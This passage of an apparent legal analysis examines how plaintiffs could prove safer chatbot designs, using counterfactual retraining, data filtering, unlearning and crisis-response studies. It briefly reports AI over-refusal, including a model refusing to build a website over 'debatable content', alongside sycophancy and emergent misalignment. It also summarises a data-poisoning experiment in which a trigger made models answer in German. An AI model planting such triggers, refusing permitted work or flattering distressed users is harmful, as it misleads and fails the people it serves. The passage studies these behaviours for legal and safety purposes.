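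A court should therefore not presume either that a published technique would have worked in a claimant's conversation or that it would have failed. The more closely the published test resembles the claimant's situation, the less she has to rely on generalization. A study of suicidal teenagers in long conversations would help the Raines more than one showing a much larger effect on blackmail. Tests that the researchers kept out of training should count most, because a company can improve a model's score on a test by training the model on it.

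### From proposal to deployment

Published techniques differ greatly in how close they had come to a real product by the relevant date. An untested proposal is the weakest evidence. Under *Sanchez*, a claimant in Texas doesn't need a prototype, so an expert might still get such a proposal to a jury, but the defendant could say that many good ideas in machine learning fail when tried. A result on a small model weakens that objection, and a result on a model of similar size and purpose weakens it further, leaving mainly questions of cost and side effects. Deployment in a competitor's product is stronger evidence still, and deployment in another of the defendant's own products is the strongest.

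The table places the techniques on this scale for a suit against OpenAI. The first date is the day GPT-4o launched, and the second is the day Adam Raine died.

| Technique | May 13, 2024 | April 11, 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | Shown on a comparable model | Shown on a comparable model | Deployed by OpenAI |
| Reasoning about written rules | Related method deployed by a rival | Deployed by OpenAI, in o1 | Deployed by OpenAI |
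| Safe completions | Not published | Not published | Deployed by OpenAI |
| Constitutional classifiers | Not published | Shown on a comparable model | Deployed by a rival |
| Persona vectors | Related method shown on small models | Related method shown on small models | Shown on small models |
| Training on reasons and advice | Not published | Not published | Deployed by a rival |

Several of these placements are debatable. PaLM was as large as many commercial models, but Wei and colleagues tested it on single questions, and OpenAI would deny that it was comparable to GPT-4o. The "related method" for written rules is Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in December 2022, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. The related method for persona vectors comes from a December 2023 study that steered Llama 2, Meta's open model, away from sycophancy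 and other traits. Constitutional classifiers were new in 2025, but other safety classifiers already existed, and OpenAI was running one on Adam's messages.

The scale measures only whether a company could have used the technique, so a technique can rank highly without reducing the harm in question. Anthropic has deployed constitutional classifiers since May 2025, for example, but it uses them to stop people from building weapons. A small study of how a model answers hints of suicide might be more useful to the Raines, although it would rank lower. The claimant needs a technique that ranks well and has also reduced something close to her injury, and in May 2024 hardly any technique met both conditions. Training against sycophancy came closest, but its effect of about ten percentage points was on questions unrelated to self-harm.

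By April 2025, she could make a stronger case against OpenAI by naming o1 as the safer alternative, if someone can show how o1 handled conversations like Adam's. The case is much stronger still for injuries in late 2026, because by then OpenAI had deployed three of the six techniques and a competitor had deployed two more.

Courts will probably be skeptical of an expert who only cites papers. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), a federal court in New Jersey excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards in his report but never applied them to the machine. An expert who lists safety papers without explaining how each technique would have fitted into the defendant's training could be excluded for the same reason. The explanation will be more convincing if the expert has tried the technique on an open model, using conversations like the claimant's, and can report what changed.

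## Retraining the model with one choice changed

If a claimant blames a company's training of its model, a technique that works on an open model is only indirect evidence. Direct proof would come from a *counterfactual training run*, which repeats the training with one choice changed to learn what that choice caused. For example, someone harmed by the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would want OpenAI to repeat the update without the reward for thumbs-up ratings. If the new version flattered users less often, by more than chance would explain, the reward helped to cause the flattery.

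A second model trained with one choice changed usually doesn't exist. Deleting a line from a system prompt takes minutes, but training adjusts billions of weights at once, so nobody can simply remove the effect of one choice afterward. Either somebody has to pay to train the second model, or the expert has to rely on a substitute.

### What a second run costs

Researchers estimate the computing in a training run with the formula

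C = 6 × P × D,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct the weight. A model with 7 billion weights that trains on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs 4.2 × 10²² operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic speed for a high-end chip of 2024, that takes about 29,000 chip-hours.

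Rental prices for chips vary, so the $3 an hour in this table is only an illustration.

| Training run | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights, 300 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10²⁰ | 510 | $1,500 |
| 7 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 | $88,000 |
| A large commercial model | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | $42 million |
| Post-training of that model, if it takes 1% of the total | 2 × 10²³ | 140,000 | $420,000 |

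The real costs would be higher. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that their runs took about 8.32 operations per weight and token instead of 6, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. The formula also leaves out salaries, data and failed attempts. A well-funded university lab could still afford the run with 7 billion weights. The large run would occupy 10,000 chips for 58 days, which might cost more than one family would recover in damages.

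Many of the alleged defects come from post-training, which helps claimants because the company would not have to repeat the whole training process. To test the thumbs-up reward, OpenAI could start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from partway through training, and repeat only what came afterward. It would need to have kept the checkpoint, the training examples, the reward signals and the code. But post-training is becoming a larger part of the work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the Chinese company's newest model as an existing one with "substantially larger post-training compute," so the 1% in the table may be much too low for recent models.

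### Why one rerun is not enough

Retraining a model with the same data and settings still produces a different model if the seed changes. The seed is a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the training text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the seed matters, using ten training runs that differed only in their seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights.

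Models of the same size had nearly the same average accuracy on multiple-choice tests whatever the random seed, but their individual answers were much less stable. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two runs of the same size scored about 0.5. If chance agreement on a four-choice question is 25%, they gave the same answer about 62% of the time. These were small models that often had to guess, so a commercial chatbot's answers would probably vary less. But a lawsuit is about particular answers, and an expert who trains one alternative model and finds that it answers the claimant's message well has shown very little, because a second run of the original recipe might have answered well too.

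Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average on some tests. D'Amour and colleagues had already described a related problem called underspecification. They trained models that differed only in their seeds and found that the models did equally well on ordinary tests but performed differently on unusual ones, such as reading eye scans from an unfamiliar type of camera. Long conversations with suicidal teenagers are rare enough in training that chatbots differing only in their seeds could also respond differently to them.

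The thing to compare is therefore a set of runs with the original choice and a set of runs with the alternative. If failure rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the alternative lowers the average failure rate by δ, the number of runs needed for each design is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²,

with the same confidence and power as in the earlier formula for counting answers. If σ is half a percentage point and δ is one point, the expert needs about four runs of each design, and in practice a few more, because the formula is too optimistic for such small numbers. Eight runs would cost $700,000 for the 7-billion-weight model and over $330 million for the large one. If the expert repeats only the post-training, they cost about $3.3 million, and starting every run from the same checkpoint also removes the variation that arises earlier.

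Variation between runs can also determine whether the claimant proves causation. Take the earlier example of a chatbot that fails on 2% of risky turns, and so fails at least once in 63.6% of conversations with 50 such turns. Suppose a safer recipe lowers the rate to 0.5% in seven runs out of ten but has no effect in the other three. If the alternative fails only in conversations where the original also fails, a successful run would prevent failure in 65% of those conversations. The average over all ten runs would be only 46%, and the claimant would fall just short of proving causation. She could answer that a careful company tests a model before release and would have discarded the three bad runs, but her proposed alternative should then include that test.

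A developer might respond that its training recipe was sound and that the model it sold came from an unlucky run. That argument would be risky, and a developer would probably avoid it, because a maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. Courts have not had to decide whether an unlucky training run counts as a manufacturing defect, and it might not, since every user received the same weights.

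### Changes with distant effects

Changing one part of the training data can also alter seemingly unrelated behavior. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect disappeared when they rewrote the examples so that the user asked for flawed code to teach a security class. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) mentions that training on archaic bird names led some models to adopt a nineteenth-century persona.

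A claimant could use these results to argue that a chatbot's cruel responses came from training data that never mentioned suicide. Her own proposal would also have to account for the results, since removing one collection of text might improve the chatbot's responses to her but worsen its responses to other people. An expert who retrains a model should therefore test it on much more than the behavior in the lawsuit.

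Partially cleaning the data can be worse than leaving it alone. *Homeopathic Learning* used poisoned examples, which connect a trigger in the user's message with a behavior an attacker wants. In one experiment, the examples were lists of numbers and the behavior was answering in German. A model trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. When the researchers added clean lists without the trigger, the model learned the behavior, and the effect grew as they added more. When they kept the total amount of data fixed, the effect was strongest with a mixture of clean and poisoned lists and almost absent at either extreme.

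They suggest that a model that sees only poisoned examples attributes the behavior to the task as a whole, while clean examples of the same task let it attribute the behavior to the trigger. Ordinary harmful text on the internet doesn't come with a deliberate trigger, so this result may seldom apply to a chatbot's conduct. But it does show that removing half of the bad examples doesn't necessarily remove half of the bad behavior. An expert who proposes a filter should test it with the share of harmful text it would have missed left in the training data.

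### Removing data and training again

O'Brien and colleagues carried out the best public example of a counterfactual training run. They tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from the training data would keep a model from learning the subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, once with all the text and several times with filtered versions.

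O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Their weak filter passed those documents to a classifier, which put the harmless ones back. As a proxy for knowledge useful to a weapon maker, they then tested each model on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

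| Filter in main stage, then final stage | Risky biology | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strong, strong | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strong, weak | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Weak, weak | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Weak, strong | 31.0% | 56.2% |

Filtering removed 59% to 67% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, with no obvious loss of general ability, and added less than 1% to the computing required. A developer could hardly argue that this was too expensive, although it would have to filter the data before training the model.

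Only one model was released for each design, so the table doesn't show directly how much of the difference is luck. On risky biology, the four filtered models scored within about one point of one another, while the unfiltered model scored almost nine points above the highest of them, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Luck is a likely explanation for differences on some other tests. When the models had to guess the last word of a passage from a story, the unfiltered model scored 47.1% and one of the filtered models scored 54.1%, but removing biology papers probably didn't cause that seven-point improvement.

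The study also shows that a plausible alternative design can fail when tested. The researchers expected that teaching a model false biology would suppress its dangerous knowledge further than filtering had. They had another model rewrite the papers with errors and added the results to the training text. The false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering, and further training on them often raised the scores. An expert who had only reasoned about this design, without training a model, would have expected lower scores.

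Filtering training data works much less well for controlling a model's behavior than its knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues cite two other groups that removed toxic and harmful text from training data. After safety training, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behavior than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for propensities, such as complying with harmful requests. A model may need to be trained on text about harmful behavior before it can learn to avoid it.

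The *Raine* complaint alleges failures of both knowledge and propensity. A filter might have kept some information about suicide methods out of the model, but it might have done nothing about the model's alleged propensity to encourage a boy and advise him not to confide in his mother, or might have made it worse. Even for knowledge, filtering helps less once a chatbot can search the web, because the filtered biology models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer.

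### Moonshot's version without the hacking data

In October 2026, Moonshot published a comparison at a much larger scale. The company found that its Kimi models were getting better at hacking with more post-training, although it had not set out to teach them this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in a late stage of general training and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. Moonshot removed both from the version it released and kept the general coding exercises. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability."

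Moonshot then gave the models recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and up to three attempts to turn each flaw into a working attack. A version trained on the security data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

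Suppose that Moonshot had released the more dangerous version, an attacker had used it to break into a company's servers, and the company had sued, naming the filtered version as the safer design. By the formula for averted failures, the chance that the filter would have stopped a given attack is between 10.5% and 21%, far below half. If the company named the old Kimi K3 instead, the minimum chance would be 63%, but Moonshot would object that K3 was a worse product in many other ways. The attacker could also have switched to a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

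The example shows that a developer can make this kind of comparison in the ordinary course of business, even on a model with nearly 3 trillion weights, if it doesn't have to train from scratch. It also shows that an apparently obvious cause may explain little of a model's behavior. After Moonshot removed the material it had blamed, most of the skill remained, presumably because the model could learn the skill from ordinary programming.

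The evidence has limits a court would notice. Moonshot wrote the test itself. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because they can examine the released weights but not the version that scored 90.5%. Moonshot also reported only one score for each version. Without several runs of each, nobody can say how much of the 9.5-point gap would remain with a different random seed.

### Smaller models and open copies

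An expert who can't afford to retrain the defendant's model can train smaller ones. At the prices above, training two designs with 410 million weights ten times each would cost about $31,000, roughly a third of the cost of one run with 7 billion weights. The expert trains both designs at several sizes, measures the difference in failure rates at each size, and extrapolates the trend to the size of the commercial model.

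Developers themselves use small models to predict how larger ones will perform. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the way models store information about language develops similarly across model sizes, so small models can predict trends in larger ones.

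Those predictions concern skill at language and other tasks, and behavior may not follow such a steady trend. Google researchers who trained PaLM models against sycophancy in 2023 found that the larger models were more sycophantic before that training. A model with 410 million weights can barely hold a conversation, let alone manipulate someone. Both outlier runs in *PolyPythias* were at the largest size, so an expert who had trained only the four smaller sizes would have had no warning of them.

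Extending the trend can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose a training change lowers the failure rate by 8 points in a model with 400 million weights, by 6 points in one with 1.6 billion and by 4 points in one with 6.4 billion. The change helped every model the expert trained, but the benefit falls by two points each time the model becomes four times larger. If the trend continues, the benefit reaches zero at about 100 billion weights, which is well within the range of commercial models. Judges have seen a similar problem in toxicology, where experts reason from high doses in mice to low doses in people, and they will want to know why the expert believes the trend continues.

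Starting from a large open model avoids most of that problem. The expert downloads the weights, applies the disputed post-training with and without the change, and compares the results. The expert usually can't rerun the earlier stages of training. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published the weights and code of Kimi K3 but not its training data, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the model from scratch.

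Retraining an open copy can show that a training choice is capable of causing the behavior. In drug cases, lawyers call this general causation and distinguish it from proof that the drug caused a particular patient's illness. The distinction matters here because the same training can affect models differently. In attempts to reproduce OpenAI's training for beneficial traits, the method worked well on OpenAI's own open model but only weakly on two other companies' models. If an expert gets the same result on three or four open models from different companies, the defendant will find it much harder to argue that its own model was an exception.

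### Tracing behavior back to the training data

Data attribution starts from the finished model and tries to identify the training examples that produced a behavior. The best-known method uses influence functions, which estimate what would have changed if one example had been missing. Let f be the behavior of interest, such as the probability of a particular harmful reply, and let L(z) be the model's error on a training example z. If the model trained on n examples, removing z changes f by approximately

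(1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the direction in which the weights would start to move if z were removed from training. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the other examples rises as the weights move, so multiplying ∇L(z) by H⁻¹ gives the actual movement. Multiplying that by ∇f gives the effect on the behavior. An expert can rank every document by this number without retraining the model.

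In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied approximate influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights to estimate how much each training document affected an output. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents. A claimant may therefore have no single website to blame, even if the method works perfectly.

The formula is often inaccurate because it assumes that training has settled at the best possible weights and that the removal makes only a small difference. Companies stop training large models before they settle, and a claimant usually wants to remove a whole category of text. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that for neural networks, the formula's estimates can be far from the results of actual retraining. The estimates are closer to the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model. The formula also works poorly for reinforcement learning,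 because the model learns from its own answers, and a change in the reward would have changed all the answers that followed.

Attribution is probably most useful in a lawsuit for choosing which retraining experiments to run. If the method flags a group of documents, an expert can remove them, train a small model several times, and see whether the behavior changes as predicted. Without that check, a jury might give a ranked list of suspicious documents more weight than it deserves.

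### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to make a finished model behave as though it had never seen certain data. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) state in *Position* that, ideally, for every message x, the altered model's probability of giving answer y, P\*(y|x), should equal that of a model retrained without the data. An expert who achieved this would get the counterfactual model for a small fraction of the price of retraining.

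Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning would not excuse a company that trained on copyrighted work without permission, because the unlawful copying happened during training. In an injury claim, by contrast, the training itself wronged nobody. The claim depends on the answer the user received, so a model that gives the same answers as a retrained one would be the right evidence.

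Current methods don't reach that ideal, as the biology experiments show. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their unfiltered model. This method disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text and preserves that activity elsewhere. On ordinary questions, the treated model seemed to have about as little of the dangerous knowledge as the filtered ones. After further training on harmless encyclopedia articles, the treated model regained much of that knowledge, while the filtered models still lacked it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it, but the treated model struggled to.

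A model that has unlearned something can therefore match a retrained model on one test and differ from it on the next. An expert who presents an unlearned model as proof of what different training data would have done needs to show that it matches a retrained model in conversations like the claimant's, which requires retraining a model for comparison. The claimant can avoid this problem by proposing the unlearned model itself as the safer design, if the technique existed at the time. She then has to prove that this model would have answered better, but not that it resembles a model that never saw the data.

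### Causal evidence without retraining

Some training runs already contain an experiment on the effect of a training choice. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, found one in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. In the context of copyright, they examined whether particular training choices had made a model memorize more of its training text. Their approach borrows partly from product liability, because they ask whether a design decision was a substantial factor in the harm.

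Pythia's training data, the Pile, combines 22 collections of text. The Pile's creators repeated the collections they considered better, so the model saw Wikipedia, for instance, up to three times. *The New York Times* has alleged that OpenAI gave the newspaper's articles extra weight when training its models. Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether repeating documents in this way makes a model memorize them.

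The Pile's creators had also set aside some documents from each collection for testing, and they had chosen them at random. A Wikipedia article that went into the training set appeared up to three times, and one that went into the test set never appeared. Nothing else distinguished the two groups on average, so the split works like a drug trial in which chance decides who gets the drug. Wei and colleagues fitted the equation

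Y = α + βT + ε,

where Y measures how well the model memorized a document, T is 1 if the document was in the training set and 0 if it wasn't, and ε covers everything else. Because chance determined T, β estimates the effect of including and repeating the document.

The comparison covered up to 1,000 documents from each collection and used four measures of memorization. One was the probability the model assigned to the text, and the strictest was whether it could continue a passage word for word. Repeating a document a few times barely affected whether this model memorized it, though most people would have expected a larger effect. The effect was very small compared with the natural differences between collections.

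Wei and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method, which assumes that training on one document does not affect how well the model handles another. If an article in the training set closely resembles one in the test set, the model partly learns both, and the comparison understates the effect. They think a single document has too little influence for this to be a serious problem.

They also asked what would have happened if Pythia's developers had left out a whole collection. No random split could answer that, because every collection was in the training data, so they turned to correlation. Earlier research suggested that a model predicts a passage better when the training data contains many similar passages. Wei and colleagues counted the similar passages, or neighbors, for a typical passage from each collection, and fitted a line through the 22 collections relating the logarithm of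 that number to the model's error. If N is the number of neighbors with all the data and N′ is the number after removing the collection, the predicted change in error is

β × log(N′/N),

where β is now the slope of that line. It is negative, so fewer neighbors mean more error. If a collection supplies 10% of its own neighbors, the logarithm is about −0.1. If it supplies 90%, the logarithm is about −2.3, and the predicted effect is 22 times as large. Most of the collections overlapped so much with the rest of the Pile that removing one would have changed little. The main exceptions were FreeLaw, which contains court opinions, and PubMed Central, which contains medical papers.

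This evidence is much weaker because the line has only 22 points and the collections differ in quality and subject as well as in number of neighbors. Wei and colleagues don't claim it proves causation, and they recommend using it to choose which experiment to pay for. They also propose that courts require developers to explain their training choices once a copyright owner has made a basic case.

### What carries over to injury cases

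The random split works for copyright because researchers can check whether the model memorized each document. The same test could help in an injury case if the claimant alleges that a chatbot repeated a passage from a website that encourages self-harm. The expert would compare passages randomly included in the training data with similar passages randomly left out.

Holding out a few documents can't show why a chatbot became sycophantic. Flattery doesn't come from a single document, and if thousands of examples together taught the model to flatter, removing a few of them would make no measurable difference. The assumption that one document doesn't affect another is a tolerable approximation for memorization, but it fails completely for sycophancy.

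Wei and colleagues also recommend that developers randomly hold out part of any data they give special emphasis, so that someone can measure its effect later. Holding out single documents would reveal little about a model's behavior, but a developer could apply the idea to whole training runs. Before adding a new reward, it could train several small models with the reward and several without it, and keep the results. This would cost very little compared with the main run.

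Many companies already run similar tests to learn which changes improve their models. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms*, a copyright suit brought by authors, Meta ran additional ablations to justify its choice of training data. A company that can run such tests to defend itself will have trouble arguing that a claimant's request for one is unreasonable. If a claimant can obtain a company's internal experiments, they are better evidence than any of the substitutes because they concern the defendant's own data and methods. Their usual weakness is that engineers measured only what interested them at the time. For example, a company may have trained one model with a reward for user ratings and one without, but recorded only which one users preferred. If it kept both models, an expert could still test them for sycophancy.

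Companies' trials on users come closest to the experiment a claimant would want. If OpenAI randomly chose who received the new model in its small trial of the April 2025 update, as is normal, the two groups of users differed only by chance. Graders could use the saved conversations to count how often each model encouraged a delusion or discouraged someone from seeking help. Real users wrote their messages in reply to the model they had, so the expert wouldn't need to guess how a user would have responded to a different answer.

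Such a trial compares one whole update with the model before it, so it can't separate the effect of the thumbs-up reward from the effects of the other changes. It may also be too short to show what happens to someone over several months. Its size is less of a problem. If 0.15% of users are at risk in a given week, as in the earlier illustration, a trial with a million people on each model would include about 1,500 people at risk in each group. If each sent two risky messages, graders would have 3,000 answers per model. That would be enough to distinguish a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate if answers from the same person were independent, but probably somewhat too few if they weren't.

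## What the alternative would cost in usefulness and new harms

A model that encourages suicide less often after retraining may also refuse to answer a nurse's question about warning signs, or end a conversation with someone who was about to ask for help. An alternative design must be safer overall and keep the product useful, so the proof must include evidence of its side effects. In Texas and the states that follow section 2(b), the claimant must supply that evidence. In California, a developer defending its design will rely heavily on the drawbacks of the claimant's alternative.

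### Which side effects count

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), the Supreme Court of California considered a high-lift loader that had no seat belt or roll bar. The injured operator argued that with them he could have stayed in his seat instead of jumping into the path of falling lumber. The maker's experts replied that a seat belt would have made the loader more dangerous, because an operator sometimes has to get out fast. They also said that the stabilizing arms he proposed would only have given the loader the abilities of a crane. The court held that jurors may consider an alternative's adverse consequences "to the product and to the consumer." It cited an earlier case about a car explosion that moving the fuel tank might have prevented, though the move might also have made more common accidents worse.

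Courts therefore consider an alternative design's price, any loss of function, and any new dangers to the same users or other people. New Jersey Courts' *5.40D-3 Design Defect* (1999), a model jury instruction, has jurors compare the safety benefits with the disadvantages, "including any diminished usefulness or diminished safety." Its notes quote the Restatement's drafters, who wrote that avoiding one injury is "of no moment" if the alternative doesn't make the product safer overall. A companion instruction, *5.40D-1 Design Defect* (1999), adds that the alternative must not make the product too expensive to market.

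A safer alternative design can be acceptable even if it makes the product somewhat less useful. In *Evans v. Lorillard Tobacco Co* (2013), the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts noted that a guard can make a machine tool slower and more expensive. The court asks whether such interference is "undue" and usually leaves the answer to the jury. The Restatement's comments, which the court quotes, also let jurors consider a product's esthetics and the range of choice among products. A chatbot's warmth might count as esthetics, so if users dislike a colder version, the developer could present that to the jury as a drawback of the alternative.

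### How often models refuse harmless questions

*Over-refusal* means declining or deflecting harmless requests. Researchers measure it by asking a model questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and counting how often it declines. They usually test the same model on harmful requests too.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a test of 21 models, which refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless questions. One declined to build a website because it would feature "debatable content." The share of harmless questions a model refused had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the share of harmful requests it complied with. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, refused only 0.80% of the harmless questions and complied with 0.16% of the harmful requests. A claimant would cite this as evidence that a chatbot can be both safe and helpful.

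The developer would cite *SSP-Bench* (2026), which used newly generated questions and found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests (a correlation of 0.84). Alibaba's later Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless questions. Models most often refused harmless questions about hate and discrimination (16.3%) and seldom refused those about illegal activities (3.3%).

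The two results may differ because the researchers tested different models with different questions. Several models in the first study almost never complied with harmful requests, which left little variation from which to detect a correlation. The choice of questions matters, because over-refusal scores in *SSP-Bench* were not significantly correlated with scores on XSTest, an older test of the same fault.

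Both studies compare models from different companies, whereas a court needs to know what happens when one developer makes one change. The best evidence that the trade-off has narrowed comes from developers. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers both resisted more harmful requests with few or no extra refusals of harmless ones. A developer that uses the newer methods probably gives up less usefulness than it would have in 2023, but the Qwen 3.5 results suggest that some models still lose a substantial amount.

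Some researchers combine the two kinds of error into one score. If T is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and R is the share of harmless ones, *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process audio, uses

2 × T × (1 − R) / (T + 1 − R).

The formula treats refusing a harmless request and complying with a harmful one as equally bad. A chatbot that refuses everything scores zero. One that refuses 98.5% of harmful requests and answers 81% of harmless ones scores 0.89. Another that achieves 90% on both scores 0.90, although it complies with nearly seven times as many harmful requests. Few jurors would agree that the two errors are equally bad if one deprived a user of a recipe and the other led to a death.

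A count of refusals also doesn't show how abrupt they were. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale on which a partial refusal with a useful, safe alternative gets a 2 and ending the conversation gets a 5, the worst score. The hard stop that the Raines propose would get a 5. But the scale assumes a harmless request, and a person who writes that he wants to die may not have requested anything.

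### Ending the conversation or staying in it

Edelson PC pleads that a reasonable company would have "implemented hard stops for self-harm and suicide conversations." The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI gave ChatGPT contradictory instructions by requiring it to keep talking about suicide without ever reinforcing the idea. They also argue that the conversation itself was part of the harm, because a confidant who is always available can replace family and friends. On this view, even a kind and sensible reply does harm if it keeps a teenager talking to ChatGPT at two in the morning instead of waking his parents.

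The lawyers at Edelson PC cite an open letter of September 17, 2025, in which a group of clinicians recommend that ChatGPT answer any expression of suicidal thoughts with a short message. The message would state that ChatGPT is not human and "cannot provide the support you need," then direct the user to a trusted person or to 988, the US crisis line. In the quoted passage, the clinicians specify what ChatGPT should write first, but not that it should then stop answering, so the passage supports an immediate referral more clearly than a shutdown.

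The argument for staying in the conversation is based on the practice of crisis lines, whose counselors ask callers directly about suicide, listen, and work out a plan with them. They generally send emergency services only as a last resort. Gould and colleagues (2007) studied 1,085 suicidal callers to American hotlines and found that their intent to die fell during the call. But the study had no comparison group, and the counselors were trained humans who could send help. Although it is reasonable evidence that talking helps, it isn't evidence that talking to ChatGPT does.

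A hard stop would also affect many people. Stanford researchers found that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used a language model for mental health purposes. OpenAI instructed its models in writing to let distressed users feel heard, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described these conversations as a chance to save people. In an interview that Edelson PC quotes, he estimated that about 1,500 of the people who die by suicide each week had probably talked about it with ChatGPT. He multiplied the worldwide number of suicides by the share of the world's population that uses ChatGPT, so the estimate can't show whether ChatGPT made any of those deaths more or less likely.

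### What a refusal does to a distressed person

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can itself harm someone who has been confiding in a chatbot. It quotes users who found such refusals "unsettling" or had to "fight with AI to get empathy." The quotations appear to come from a 2024 study in which Siddals and colleagues interviewed 19 people. They show that a refusal can feel like rejection, but nobody measured whether the users were worse off a week later.

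*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject. In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help. After that, the chatbots differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stopped recommending help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten.

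Neither giving up on a referral quickly nor persisting with it is obviously safer. The chatbots that gave up sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, which is close to the Raines' complaint. Yet the Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in only 0.7% of its replies once the subject had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna did well on both measures, keeping up its referral through about eight refusals and later asking about safety in 90.7% of its replies.

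Nepal and colleagues write that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They note that most people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide don't call it, and that those with the worst symptoms are often the most reluctant to get help. A chatbot that shows the number and ends the conversation may therefore leave many users with nobody to talk to.

The study also suggests an alternative that neither side in *Raine* has proposed. Programs that train ordinary people to help in a suicidal crisis teach them to ask what is keeping the person from getting help. The chatbots asked this in only 2.0% of the replies that urged outside help. A developer could add the question to a system prompt in an afternoon, but whether it would work is untested. The study's conversations were also artificial, since the user had no history and the chatbots ran without their consumer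 apps' instructions.

Studies that grade replies can't show how those replies affect users. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which examines how models respond to suicidal users, acknowledges that its measures don't establish whether a reply would make anyone more likely to seek help. Establishing that takes a trial with real people, and the few existing trials tested other products. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults to Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, a larger improvement than in the waiting-list group. But staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when necessary, which nobody does for most ChatGPT users.

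A defense lawyer might cite Maples and colleagues' 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion app. Thirty of them said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If they were right, a hard stop could have deprived them of that help. But a survey of current users can't include anyone who died, and students who disliked the app had probably stopped using it.

### Designs between the two

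Most of the middle designs keep the conversation going but withhold dangerous information. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had been training its models to do this since early 2023. If so, the claimant's alternative is a more reliable version of what OpenAI was already trying to build, and it would make the model only slightly less useful. BMJ's *LLMs and mental health* (2025) argues that gradual improvement of this kind is not enough. By OpenAI's count, GPT-5 still gave nearly half as many undesired answers about self-harm as GPT-4o.

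A chatbot can also hand the user over to a person. In a 2025 interview with Psychiatric Times, a clinician, Dr. Whiteside, recommended matching the response to the urgency. If the user were in acute danger, the chatbot would offer to connect them to 988 and keep suggesting ways to lower stress during the call. In BACP's *When AI starts sounding like a therapist*, a British trainee counselor likewise proposed a "Crisis Mode" that connects people to human help in real time. Handing people over avoids the worst feature of a hard stop, but it requires enough people to answer. If false alarms sent millions of extra people to 988 each week, callers in danger would wait longer, and a court would count that kind of harm to others.

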